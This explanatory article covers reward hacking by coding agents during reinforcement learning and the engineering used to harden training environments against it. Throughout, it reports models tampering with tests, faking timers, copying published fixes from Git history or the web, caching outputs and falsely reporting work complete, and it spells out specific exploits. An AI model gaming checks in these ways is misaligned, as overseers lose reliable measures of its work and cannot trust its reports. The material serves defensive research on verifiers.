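# Hardening reinforcement-learning environments against reward hacking

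## Reward hacking, training environments and what was asked for in 2021

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For a model that repairs software, the usual proxy is that all tests pass. The model can make the tests pass by fixing the software, but also by tampering with the tests, copying the fix from a place that was off limits, or writing code that handles only the tested cases.

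Coding agents are language models that work on software projects by using tools to read files, edit them and run commands. AI laboratories now train these agents on huge collections of automatically scored tasks, and the agents often find ways to score without doing the work. The laboratories' main practical response is hardening, which means changing a task so that cheating no longer earns reward but correct solutions still do. Engineers isolate the grader, hide the tests, audit the tasks and fix the loopholes they find. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed this problem as "proxy gaming" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and called for proxies that stay reliable when models are optimised against them. It is an open question whether hardening produces such proxies or is a workaround that lasts until models get better at finding loopholes.

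### The training loop

A coding agent learns from environments, each consisting of one training task and everything needed to run and score it. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, a Tencent study, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) divide an environment into five parts: the instruction, the workspace of files, the verifier (the program that scores the result, also called the grader), a rule for the form of the agent's answer, and sometimes a reference solution.

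Many of these tasks come from the history of real software projects. Suppose a library misread dates in leap years until a programmer fixed it. The environment's builders restore the version before the fix, write an instruction that describes the bug, and keep the fix as the reference solution. The verifier runs tests that expose the bug. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, has agents do most of this work, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It then runs the verifier on both versions to check that tests for the bug fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and that tests that passed before the fix still pass after it. Xiaomi's engineers, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), require the same outcome in eight reruns, which removes tests that pass or fail by chance.

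The training loop starts when the policy, the model being trained, receives the instruction and the workspace. It explores the workspace, edits files, runs commands and submits a patch. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In Reflection's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. The verifier then runs its tests on the result. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. A training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights slightly, and the updated model moves on to the next batch of tasks. Reflection started with a pool of several million tasks, kept nearly one million, and generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

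The basic form of this loop does not check why the tests passed. Lu and colleagues give each attempt both the verifier's score and a true verdict on whether the code is correct. They count an attempt as a reward hack if it passes the verifier's tests but the true verdict is that the code is wrong. They could measure this because their experiment included a separate auditor hidden from the training process. A laboratory training on ordinary repositories usually has only the tests that come with the repository, so it lacks the true verdict. The engineers at Reflection write that passing a verifier does not necessarily mean a solution is valid, and they have a second model review the passing patches and withhold the reward where it finds a hack.

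### Why cheating takes hold where honest success is rare

How strongly a cheat takes hold depends on the update. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024); Reflection trains Beam's coding skills with a method of the same type. The policy makes a group of attempts at one task. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", A, which measures how far its reward r lies above or below the rest of the group:

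A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (fragment of text) the model produced in the attempt gets the same A, so the step where the agent cheated gets the same credit as the careful reading before it. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities, so one cheat doesn't immediately dominate the model's behavior.

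Now take a hard task and eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail. The eighth cheats and passes. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The cheat gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65. Each honest failure gets about −0.38. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The convention matters a little, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, points out; the sample version gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

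With pass-or-fail rewards, A depends only on the share of the group that passes, which is how *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets the calculation up. If that share is q, a pass gets √((1 − q)/q) and a failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)). For a group of eight:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
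| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If the same cheat occurs in an easier task, where six honest attempts also pass and one fails, its advantage drops to +0.38, a seventh of its value on the hard task. The six honest solutions also get +0.38 each, so they receive most of the positive reinforcement, whereas on the hard task all of it goes to the cheat.

In the top row, all eight attempts fail, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a single attempt cheats successfully, the group produces a strong training signal in favour of cheating. The habit then reinforces itself. When two attempts in eight cheat, each gets a smaller advantage, but the total over the cheating attempts rises from 2.65 to about 3.46, and with four it reaches 4. When all eight cheat successfully, the advantages are zero again, so training on this task can no longer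 correct the habit.

The problem arises when attempts are compared with each other and the only one that passes is dishonest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage on questions where nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. But removing the division would not fix the problem, because the cheat would still have an advantage of +0.875 and the failures −0.125.

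Something like the eight-attempt case has occurred in real training. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, with a score that combined correctness and speed. An early, smaller model often returned the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. The researchers suggest that when the model could not write correct code, the hacked programs were probably the only ones with a positive reward, so the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. They did not test this explanation separately, although their first remedy is consistent with it. They switched to a more capable starting model, which could earn reward without hacking from the beginning. That helped, but the stronger model found a subtler shortcut, optimising the easy part and leaving the computationally demanding part untouched, and the team had to add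 stricter checks.

Lu and colleagues sorted 256 training repositories by how often the model solved them at the start, then trained it without any defence against hacking. Early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on the hard tasks (solved at most 6% of the time) than on the easy ones (more than 35%). With 16 attempts per group, a 6% solve rate means about one honest success per group, so the arithmetic above applies almost unchanged. The run also shows the feedback, as hacking stayed low for about 50 steps, then rose sharply, and made up about two thirds of attempts in the last ten of the 160 steps. The exact speeds should be treated with caution because the model was small, at 4 billion parameters, and the researchers had first fine-tuned it on a mixture that included 3,000 examples of hacking, so it did not have to discover the idea itself.

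Laboratories want hard tasks, because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering for difficulty as well as for quality. Reflection's engineers also remove tasks that look hard for the wrong reasons, such as missing context or a question with no possible answer, and they note that impossible questions can themselves lead to hacking. Even after this filtering, a remaining loophole does the most damage in the tasks from which the model can learn the most.

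### The request of 2021

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a research agenda. It has four parts: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems towards what people value) and systemic safety (protecting the wider setting in which the systems run). Section 4.3, in the alignment part, discusses proxy gaming and starts from the claim that proxies for our objectives are brittle. Most of its examples involve people, such as bounties on cobras that led people to breed them, and students who take easy courses to protect their grades. One involves an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

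Hendrycks and colleagues write that systems encoding proxies must become "more robust to optimizers", which they equate with becoming more adversarially robust. They give the example of a neural network that has learned what people want and serves as the reward function for another network. Maximising that reward can lead the second network to inputs on which the first is wrong, much as an attacker looks for an image that fools a classifier. They therefore ask for work to make learned reward functions adversarially robust and to "regularly test them for exploitable loopholes". They also propose monitoring as a separate defence. Detectors could spot deceptive or unexpected behaviour and help decide when to stop an agent, and other systems could check claims that a person has no time to check. The researchers develop these ideas mainly for rewards based on human approval, which deception can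 inflate, but they expect much of the work to help with proxy gaming in general.

The request included looking for loopholes from the start, so that is no reason to dismiss hardening. The requirement to be "adversarially robust" is harder to meet. Section 2.2 of the 2021 paper criticises earlier research for concentrating on tiny, bounded changes to an input. It calls for defences against attacks that are plainly visible and attacks whose form nobody knows in advance, and it notes that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. A coding agent seeking reward is close to the attacker described there, because it has no reason to keep its changes small and the defenders don't know its moves in advance.

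The paper's introduction also warns about patching. The Internet began as an academic tool without security in mind, and the paper describes its defences, after decades of security patches, as "still incomplete and increasingly complex". The example is there to support starting safety work early, before bad designs become hard to change, and not to make a point about reward functions. But it is also a reason to worry about any plan that relies on patching a million environments.

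The 2021 proposal concerned *learned* reward functions, but most rewards for coding are now programs. As recently as *DeepSeekMath*, a learned reward model supplied the scores for GRPO, and the developers experimented with retraining it as the policy improved. A year later, the same company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used compilers and predefined tests to score code. Its developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. For code, they therefore replaced the learned reward model instead of making it robust, while other researchers kept working on reward signals designed to resist optimisation.

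Replacing learned reward functions with test suites made loopholes easier to fix but gave the system being trained more ways to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that machine-learning systems "cannot become error-free with short code patches", since their behaviour lies in weights that nobody wrote by hand. A test suite is ordinary software, so an engineer can read it, find a hole, close it and check that it stays closed. This made the loophole-hunting half of the 2021 request much easier to carry out. But an optimiser working against a learned reward function of the 2021 kind could only vary the output being scored, whereas a coding agent acts on a computer where it may be able to reach the tests, the grader and sometimes the answer. Tests also check only a sample of the behaviour that the instruction asks for, so even a grader that the agent cannot tamper with can accept wrong code.

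### Six questions for judging a repair

Replaying a cheat and checking whether it still earns reward is an easy way to confirm that one hole in one environment has been closed. Whether hardening comes close to what was asked for in 2021 depends on more than closing that hole.

1. Does a repair stop exploits that nobody listed? When Xiaomi's team sent an agent to attack environments that they had already cleaned, it found many routes that they had never seen in training and that their cleaning did not cover. A list of known cheats is a poor guide to the unknown ones.

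2. Does it hold against attackers stronger than its testers? The same team, by its account in *MiMo-V2.6*, repeated the cleaning until the attacking agent could find no successful exploit in any environment. That is a result about that agent. The policy keeps improving during training, and next year's policy will start from further ahead.

3. Do correct solutions still pass? A verifier that rejects everything is impossible to hack and useless. Wrong rejections also do a less obvious harm. They make honest success rarer within the group, and so, by the arithmetic of GRPO, they raise the advantage of whatever cheat remains.

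4. Does the cost stay bearable as environments multiply? One hour of expert attention for each of a million tasks comes to about 500 working years. Any method that needs a person to study each environment is out of the question at that scale, and even automated repair has to be cheap.

5. Does it reach tasks that no program can check? Xiaomi also trains its models on professional documents and on visual design, where other models do part of the grading against written criteria. There the proxy is once again a neural network, and the original wording of the 2021 request applies directly.

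6. Does it change what the model is inclined to do? Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the objective written down for a system need not be the one it pursues in practice. A model that has lost the opportunity to cheat and a model that would not cheat anyway earn the same score in a perfectly hardened environment. The difference only shows in the next place where somebody has left a hole open.

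## Keeping the agent away from the grader and the answers

In the simplest kind of environment, the agent and the verifier share a container, an isolated software workspace that behaves like a small computer. When the agent stops, the verifier runs there and records a score. The agent can therefore access everything the score depends on. It can edit the tests or the program that runs them, and in a task that rewards speed, it can interfere with the clock. If the container also holds the expected answers, the agent can copy them.

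Instructions alone do not stop an agent from tampering with the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) told models in capital letters not to modify the tests, but when Anthropic's Claude models cheated, they mostly did so by modifying them. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which describes agents that write GPU code, treats such rules as guidance and relies on other mechanisms for enforcement.

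### Six barriers and what gets past them

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a thorough set of barriers. It is a benchmark from Klavis AI for testing finished models, not for training them, but protecting a verifier is the same problem in both. In each of its 69 tasks, an agent carries one codebase through 5 to 15 successive requests. The researchers designed their verifiers on the assumption that the agent's code may be hostile. They also attacked these verifiers themselves and published some of the attacks that beat early versions, so readers can see what each barrier misses.

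The simplest barrier is to write-protect the tests. The environment can do this with file permissions, or it can let the agent edit anything and restore the original test files before scoring, as Zhong and colleagues did. Either way, the agent gains nothing by deleting or rewriting a test. But tests depend on a test runner, libraries and configuration files, and an intact test is worthless if the agent has tampered with the runner. In one attack by Zeng and colleagues, on a task about modernising a Java project, a planted component replaced the runner and reported every test as passing. The verifier now loads its own runner first. The agent can also still read write-protected tests, so it can write code that handles only the cases it sees.

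Grading in a fresh sandbox removes most of these dependencies. When the agent stops, the environment copies a list of output files into a clean container with its own tests and tools. Altered settings and programs still running on the agent's machine stay behind. This blocks more when fewer files are copied. A report-writing task needs only one file, but software work produces a whole tree of source files. Zeng and colleagues copy the agent's workspace into the verifier's container, leaving out the compiled files in some tasks. The verifier then has to run the agent's code in that container, where the code could alter the clean setup.

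A compiled file is hard to inspect and may not match the source code beside it, so the verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* ignore any compiled program the agent left and build a new one from source. The agent can still cheat through the build, because the build follows instructions that the agent wrote. In a task that asked for a new compiler for a data format, an attack hid a packed copy of the official compiler among the project's files, and the submission passed. The researchers responded by scanning every file the agent can write, including the contents of compressed files, for code from the original project.

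These verifiers run the rebuilt program under an unprivileged user account, so the agent's code can neither write to the file that holds the reward nor read the expected outputs. Before the researchers added such limits, a program in one task read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 test cases, and in another task a background process overwrote the reward with a pass. The verifier now also ends all of the agent's processes before it computes the reward. The account cannot stop a program from doing things that need no special rights, such as returning answers it already contains.

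Tasks that reward speed need a trustworthy clock. Zhong and colleagues recount a case reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's model o3 replaced the time function that the scoring relied on. Running the timer in a separate process stops the code being timed from altering it. Zeng and colleagues' verifier builds the timing program and the reference library itself, and confirms that the function it times is the one the library calls. Even with an accurate clock, one attack made an encryption function look 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution, by storing results and returning them whenever an input was repeated. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

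Hidden tests stop the agent from writing code for the exact cases that decide the score. *Multi-step SWE* hides most of its graded cases and generates the inputs for speed tasks at grading time. When an official test suite is public, the verifiers add altered versions of its tests whose answers the agent has never seen. Hiding tests does not help if a trivial answer is right most of the time. For example, a program that gives every element of a web page the same common layout value would get many values right, so the verifier for that task credits an element only when all its values are correct.

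A verifier also needs a rule for when grading breaks down. In *Multi-step SWE*, the agent earns zero when its code does not build, when grading runs out of time, or when a group of tests leaves out some of the cases it was supposed to run. Otherwise an agent could gain by keeping the tests from running.

Zeng and colleagues checked each new barrier against the attack that prompted it and against the reference solutions. These checks are good evidence that the known holes are closed and that at least one correct answer still passes. They don't show how many unknown holes remain or how much each barrier contributes.

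### How much the barriers reduced cheating

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured the contributions separately. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a data set from fragments. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt individually or in chains. Every step can be solved honestly, but the agent can also take shortcuts, such as using a folder of precomputed answers left beside the input files. Thaman modelled the unhardened version on common practice, with the grading script and its supporting data in the same workspace as the task, and planted no traps in it.

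The benchmark scores correctness and honesty separately, so a run can be both correct and dishonest. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the right answer, and a rule-based detector searches the log of commands and file accesses for six classes of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

The evaluation covered thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, none of them a current frontier model. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base but had mainly supervised training afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning may increase exploits, but it doesn't isolate the effect because the two models'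 entire training after the base model differed.

Thaman then applied four hardening measures, first one at a time and then together.

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, protected files, strict reading of outputs | 3.8% |
| Removal of grading data and limits on file access | 4.1% |
| Checks that tie each step's output to its input | 4.4% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
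| All four | 0.8% |

Honest work barely suffered. The success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 available, so some exploits must have been open to more than one remedy. Even so, no single measure came close to the combined result. (The 13 models' published rates average only about 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline presumably includes harder or longer tasks.)

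These numbers are the clearest evidence that access control takes little effort and works against current models. They are weaker evidence that it would work during training. The drop is partly a matter of definition, because an agent can't read a folder that has been removed, and a model that looked for the folder and then gave up counts as honest. Also, no model in the experiment had learned from thousands of rewarded attempts inside the hardened version. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep developing it as models improve.

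Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks that kept the same loopholes but required more honest work. A successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. The two Claude models that had never cheated on the original tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, though neither increase was significant on its own. Lu and colleagues likewise found that hacking emerged sooner on hard tasks during training.

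### Code for graphics processors

When an agent is trained to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, the reward depends on both correctness and speed, so the agent can cheat by faking either or both. In KernelBench, a common set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, the model must replace a reference operation with a faster version.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its optimising agent achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of these tasks. Excluding tasks with known flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times, which removed more than three quarters of the apparent gain. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, which may account for part of the drop.

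Many of these exploits did not require access to the grader. KernelBench tested each kernel on a single input configuration, and some tasks had outputs that hardly varied or were so small that rounding errors hid a wrong answer. Researchers at Sakana AI built a replacement, robust-kbench, that varies the starting values and input settings and measures running time in several ways. These changes make the tests more demanding, which isolating the agent from the grader would not have done.

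*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. File permissions keep the agent from changing the scripts that check and time its kernels, and the agent has no web search. The system also forbids falling back on ready-made library functions, compares each kernel with the reference on five random inputs, and averages repeated timings after a warm-up. The researchers call the environment "non-hackable", but a kernel could pass on five inputs and still be wrong on others.

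Answers can also leak through reused memory, which file permissions do not prevent. The verifier usually runs the reference operation first, and the processor may then assign the same memory, with the correct result still in it, to the kernel under test. A kernel that leaves part of its output unwritten can then pass because the correct values are already there. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the reference result in place until the comparison is finished, so the processor cannot reassign that memory to the kernel.

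Baronio and colleagues used cruder rules when an early Kevin model kept returning the reference implementation. They gave zero reward to any program that contained the library calls in question or any error-handling commands, because the model had used those commands to fall back on the reference. Such a filter is easy to add and its decisions are hard to dispute, but it also rejects correct kernels that contain a harmless error handler.

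### Answers in the repository's history and on the web

An agent can find the answer without touching the grader. Most software projects use Git, which stores every past version of the code. When an environment's builders return a project to the version before a fix, the later versions, including the fix, can remain in Git. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark made from real bugs in public projects, had this flaw. A user reported it in September 2025 as issue 465 on SWE-bench's project page, titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) cites the issue among the known loopholes. The maintainers already had code to remove later history and had believed it was sufficient.

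Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured the effect of this kind of leak in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain). An auditing model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The agent had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the stored history in 9%. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. Cursor's engineers then replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

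Copied fixes made up 63% of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model lost access. The model could apparently have solved most of the tasks where it copied the fix without doing so. Leakage is therefore a worse problem for training than the drop in scores suggests, because if a copied fix earns full reward, the update reinforces looking it up even on tasks the model could have solved. These figures come from one company's study of its own and its competitors' models, and Jain notes that the size of the gaps depends on the prompts. Cursor also used copies of the SWE-bench environments from before the maintainers' repair.

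Agents that can't find an answer in local files may look for it online. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after engineers cleaned the local copy of a project, agents searched GitHub for the project and its fix. An environment has to close both routes, but the network is harder to restrict because agents often need to download packages for legitimate work. In *Multi-step SWE*, 56 of the 69 tasks block all connections except to the model, while the 13 that involve moving old software to newer versions keep public network access.

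Programmers read a project's earlier history to find out why a line of code exists, so deleting all of it makes the task less like real work. Superconductor, another company that caught agents searching for published fixes, removes everything later than the starting version and keeps what came before. This is more realistic than Cursor's approach of keeping a single version, but it requires finding every place where Git could still hold a later copy, and SWE-bench's first clean-up missed some.

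The same leaks occur in training. Xiaomi's engineers had to remove published fixes from their environments. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai admitted its model GLM-5.2 learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and probe hidden tests. If this second-hand account is right, Z.ai's protections had gaps that the model learned to exploit.

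No sandbox can remove a fix that the model remembers from its original training data. Zeng and colleagues checked for remembered code in one speed task by measuring the share of the agents' lines that also appear word for word in the original project. The median was 9% and the maximum 21%, including ordinary lines that match by chance. This suggests that the agents wrote most of the code themselves, though the measure would miss code that a model remembered but reworded.

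### What hiding the tests costs

Hiding the tests prevents a good deal of cheating, but a developer fixing a bug can normally read and run them. To compare the alternatives, Zhong and colleagues took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark, and altered the tests to contradict the instruction. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instruction implies 2. They told the models to follow the instruction and to stop if the tests were faulty. No solution that followed the instruction could pass, so every pass was a cheat. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other.

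When the researchers hid the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, because an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. Most of the few remaining passes came from code that tried to handle unexpected requirements in general. Hiding the tests also meant that the models solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented tampering, but the amount of cheating that remained depended on the model. On the contradictory tests, more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models consisted of modifying the tests, so read-only access stopped most of them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods that still worked, such as recognising a particular test or redefining when two values count as equal.

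The loss from hiding tests probably overstates the cost to honest work. The researchers read some of the transcripts that a monitoring model had flagged on the *original* tasks, with the tests visible, and most were indeed cheating. Some of the lost passes may therefore have been dishonest ones. Visible tests are also a more generous arrangement than the benchmark intended. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the usual procedure: the model receives the code before the fix and the description of the problem, and the scoring tests run on its patch afterwards. (Thaman writes that SWE-bench leaves its test files where the agent can read them, which would apply to the project's existing tests and not to those written for the fix.)

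Hiding the tests has a drawback, though, because the instruction often omits something they require. A test may require a particular error message that the bug report never mentions. A competent programmer who could see the test would notice and comply, but an agent that can't see it has to guess, so honest success depends partly on luck. According to 2024 OpenAI figures that Zeng and colleagues cite, the annotators who produced SWE-bench Verified flagged 38.3% of sampled tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

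Hiding the grader's data from the agent may also make shortcuts more tempting. In Thaman's chained tasks, cheating rose sharply when chains reached five steps, and the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman interprets this to mean that shortcuts become more attractive once agents can't verify their own work. But longer chains are also harder, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

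*Multi-step SWE* tries to keep the benefits of both arrangements. Many of its steps give the agent public tests to run while it works, and the verifier grades mostly on different, hidden tests. To keep the hidden tests fair, the paper derives the instruction and the verifier from the same published material, such as a language standard, and tests only behaviour visible from outside the program. In one task about web-page layout, the agent passed every public test but got the sizes of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden ones, so a verifier that used the public tests alone would have rewarded the mistake. But agents tended to stop once the public tests had passed. In 52% of failed steps, they reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem.

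Software engineers with at least five years of experience reviewed every task twice to make the hidden tests fair, which would take too much labor for a laboratory's training set. The method also requires a published standard or an existing program to test against, and an ordinary bug report doesn't come with either.

Zhong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, letting a model end the attempt by reporting that the task was faulty. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. In training with a pass-or-fail reward, however, reporting a faulty task would receive the same zero as a failed attempt, so the update would not favor reporting over failing. If reports were rewarded, the policy could learn to make them on tasks that were merely difficult.

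## Tests that accept wrong solutions

An agent can earn full reward for a program that doesn't work without tampering with the grader, seeing the tests or looking anything up. This happens when the tests check only part of what the instruction requires, a mismatch called the specification gap. Isolating the grader cannot close this gap, because the agent doesn't need to bypass the isolation to earn the reward.

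### A wrong program that passes

Lu and colleagues give an example from their training runs. The task is to take a whole number a and find the largest value of gcd(a XOR b, a AND b) over all b from 1 to a − 1. Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, XOR gives a 1 in each binary position where the two numbers' bits differ, and AND gives a 1 where both bits are 1. The sample tests covered only a = 3 and a = 7, and the answer is 1 for both. The policy passed with a program that returns 1 for every a of the form 2^k − 1 (3, 7, 15, 31 and so on).

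The program goes wrong at a = 15. When a = 2^k − 1, its binary form is a row of k ones, so a XOR b is a − b, and a AND b is b. The task is then to maximize gcd(a − b, b), which equals gcd(a, b). The maximum is the largest divisor of a other than a itself. This is 1 when a is prime, as 3 and 7 are, but 15 is 3 × 5, so the correct answer is 5, which b = 5 gives because gcd(10, 5) = 5.

| a | Correct answer | Program's answer |
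|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 |
| 63 | 21 | 1 |
| 255 | 85 | 1 |

If the program handles all other numbers correctly, it fails for only four values of a up to 1,000 (15, 63, 255 and 511). A test on a random number would almost certainly miss the mistake, so a useful test has to use a value for which the shortcut fails.

It is hard to say whether this program is a cheat. It meets Lu and colleagues' definition of a hack, but a student who checked two cases and generalised too quickly would write the same program in good faith. The training update reinforces the program either way.

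To study this weakness alone, the researchers built 32 tasks with read-only tests, a separate grading process and a clean workspace, but only two or three sample cases each. Over 60 training steps, 22.3% of attempts passed with wrong programs. Isolation repaired none of the tasks because they already had every isolation measure the team used. Having a model write more test cases repaired 30.

### An audit of training environments

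*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) attempts to measure how common such gaps are. The first version appeared in June 2026, and two later versions correct several of its results.

The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote patches meant to pass a task's existing tests while getting the behaviour wrong. It had up to three rounds, and in the second and third it could use logs of its earlier failures. Rajan's pipeline then applied each patch in the task's own container and ran the project's tests. In version 1, a task counted as hackable if at least one patch passed, which happened for 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%).

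That count included every passing patch, on the assumption that a model asked for a wrong patch had written one. Version 2 compares each passing patch with the reference solution, first line by line and then by running both on the same inputs. Seven of the 25 passing patches were the correct fix, and three tasks had no other passing patch. The corrected rate is 11 of 49. This rate still depends on what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the reference and be a valid fix.

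| A task is hackable if a passing patch … | Tasks out of 49 |
|---|---|
| exists at all (version 1) | 14 (28.6%) |
| behaves differently from the reference on some input | 11 (22.4%) |
| looks like a real hack to a person who reads it | 8 (16.3%) |
| differs on an input that the bug report describes | 4 (8.2%) |

The rate also depends on the attacker. It rose to 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the second definition in the table, but that attacker could see 30 lines of the reference solution, which a policy in training could not. Without those lines, the rate was 32.0%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so none of these percentages is a good estimate for coding tasks in general. Rajan also attacked a small sample from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. The tests for four of 16 usable tasks accepted a supposedly wrong patch, but for at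 least one of the four, the passing patches were equivalent to the real fix, according to their own descriptions.

To help people who assemble training sets decide what to keep, Rajan combines four measurements into an environment quality score between 0 and 1:

EQS = 0.35 V + 0.30 (1 − H) + 0.20 F + 0.15 D

V measures how well the tests separate right patches from wrong ones. H is the share of the attacker's patches that pass. F measures how well a model's verdicts on the patches match the results of running them. D uses the success rates of public models to estimate whether a policy could learn from the task. Tasks that score above 0.70 stay in the set, those between 0.40 and 0.70 go to repair, and those below 0.40 are dropped. The audit kept 38 of 50 tasks, sent 11 to repair and dropped one. Rajan set the weights by judgement and did not tune them.

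A weighted average is a questionable way to find holes, because a policy needs only one. If one attack in three succeeds, the second term falls by only 0.10, which good marks elsewhere can easily offset. Of the 11 tasks that were hackable under the corrected count, only eight had been sent to repair based on their scores.

Version 1 also offered evidence that real models benefit from weak tests. Across 134 models with public results, the success rate was 14 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on others of similar difficulty. The later versions withdraw most of this claim. Flagging tasks at random produces a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three false positives reduces the gap to 7.6 points.

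Version 2 added the evidence that bears most directly on training. Rajan took recorded attempts that had passed their tests from SWE-smith, a public collection used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. No attacker was involved. Rajan executed 873 of the attempts, and 19.4% contained a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. Some differences are harmless, so this is an upper limit on the share of wrong fixes within that comparison. A model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes.

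Version 3 extends the search to 5,016 attempts and finds 324 wrong fixes, or about 6.5%. In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from NVIDIA, 2.3% of 384 attempts were wrong fixes. Most of these were partial repairs or broke something else. On two tasks, however, the tests covered only unrelated work that developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that ignored the reported bug earned full reward. Models made all of these judgements, and no person checked them.

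### Tests that reject correct work

Conversely, tests can require something that the instruction never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems.

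In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, was to show type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. For example, the developers of the mathematics library sympy fixed three bugs in a single change. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

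The 59.4% applies to problems selected because a strong model kept failing them, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

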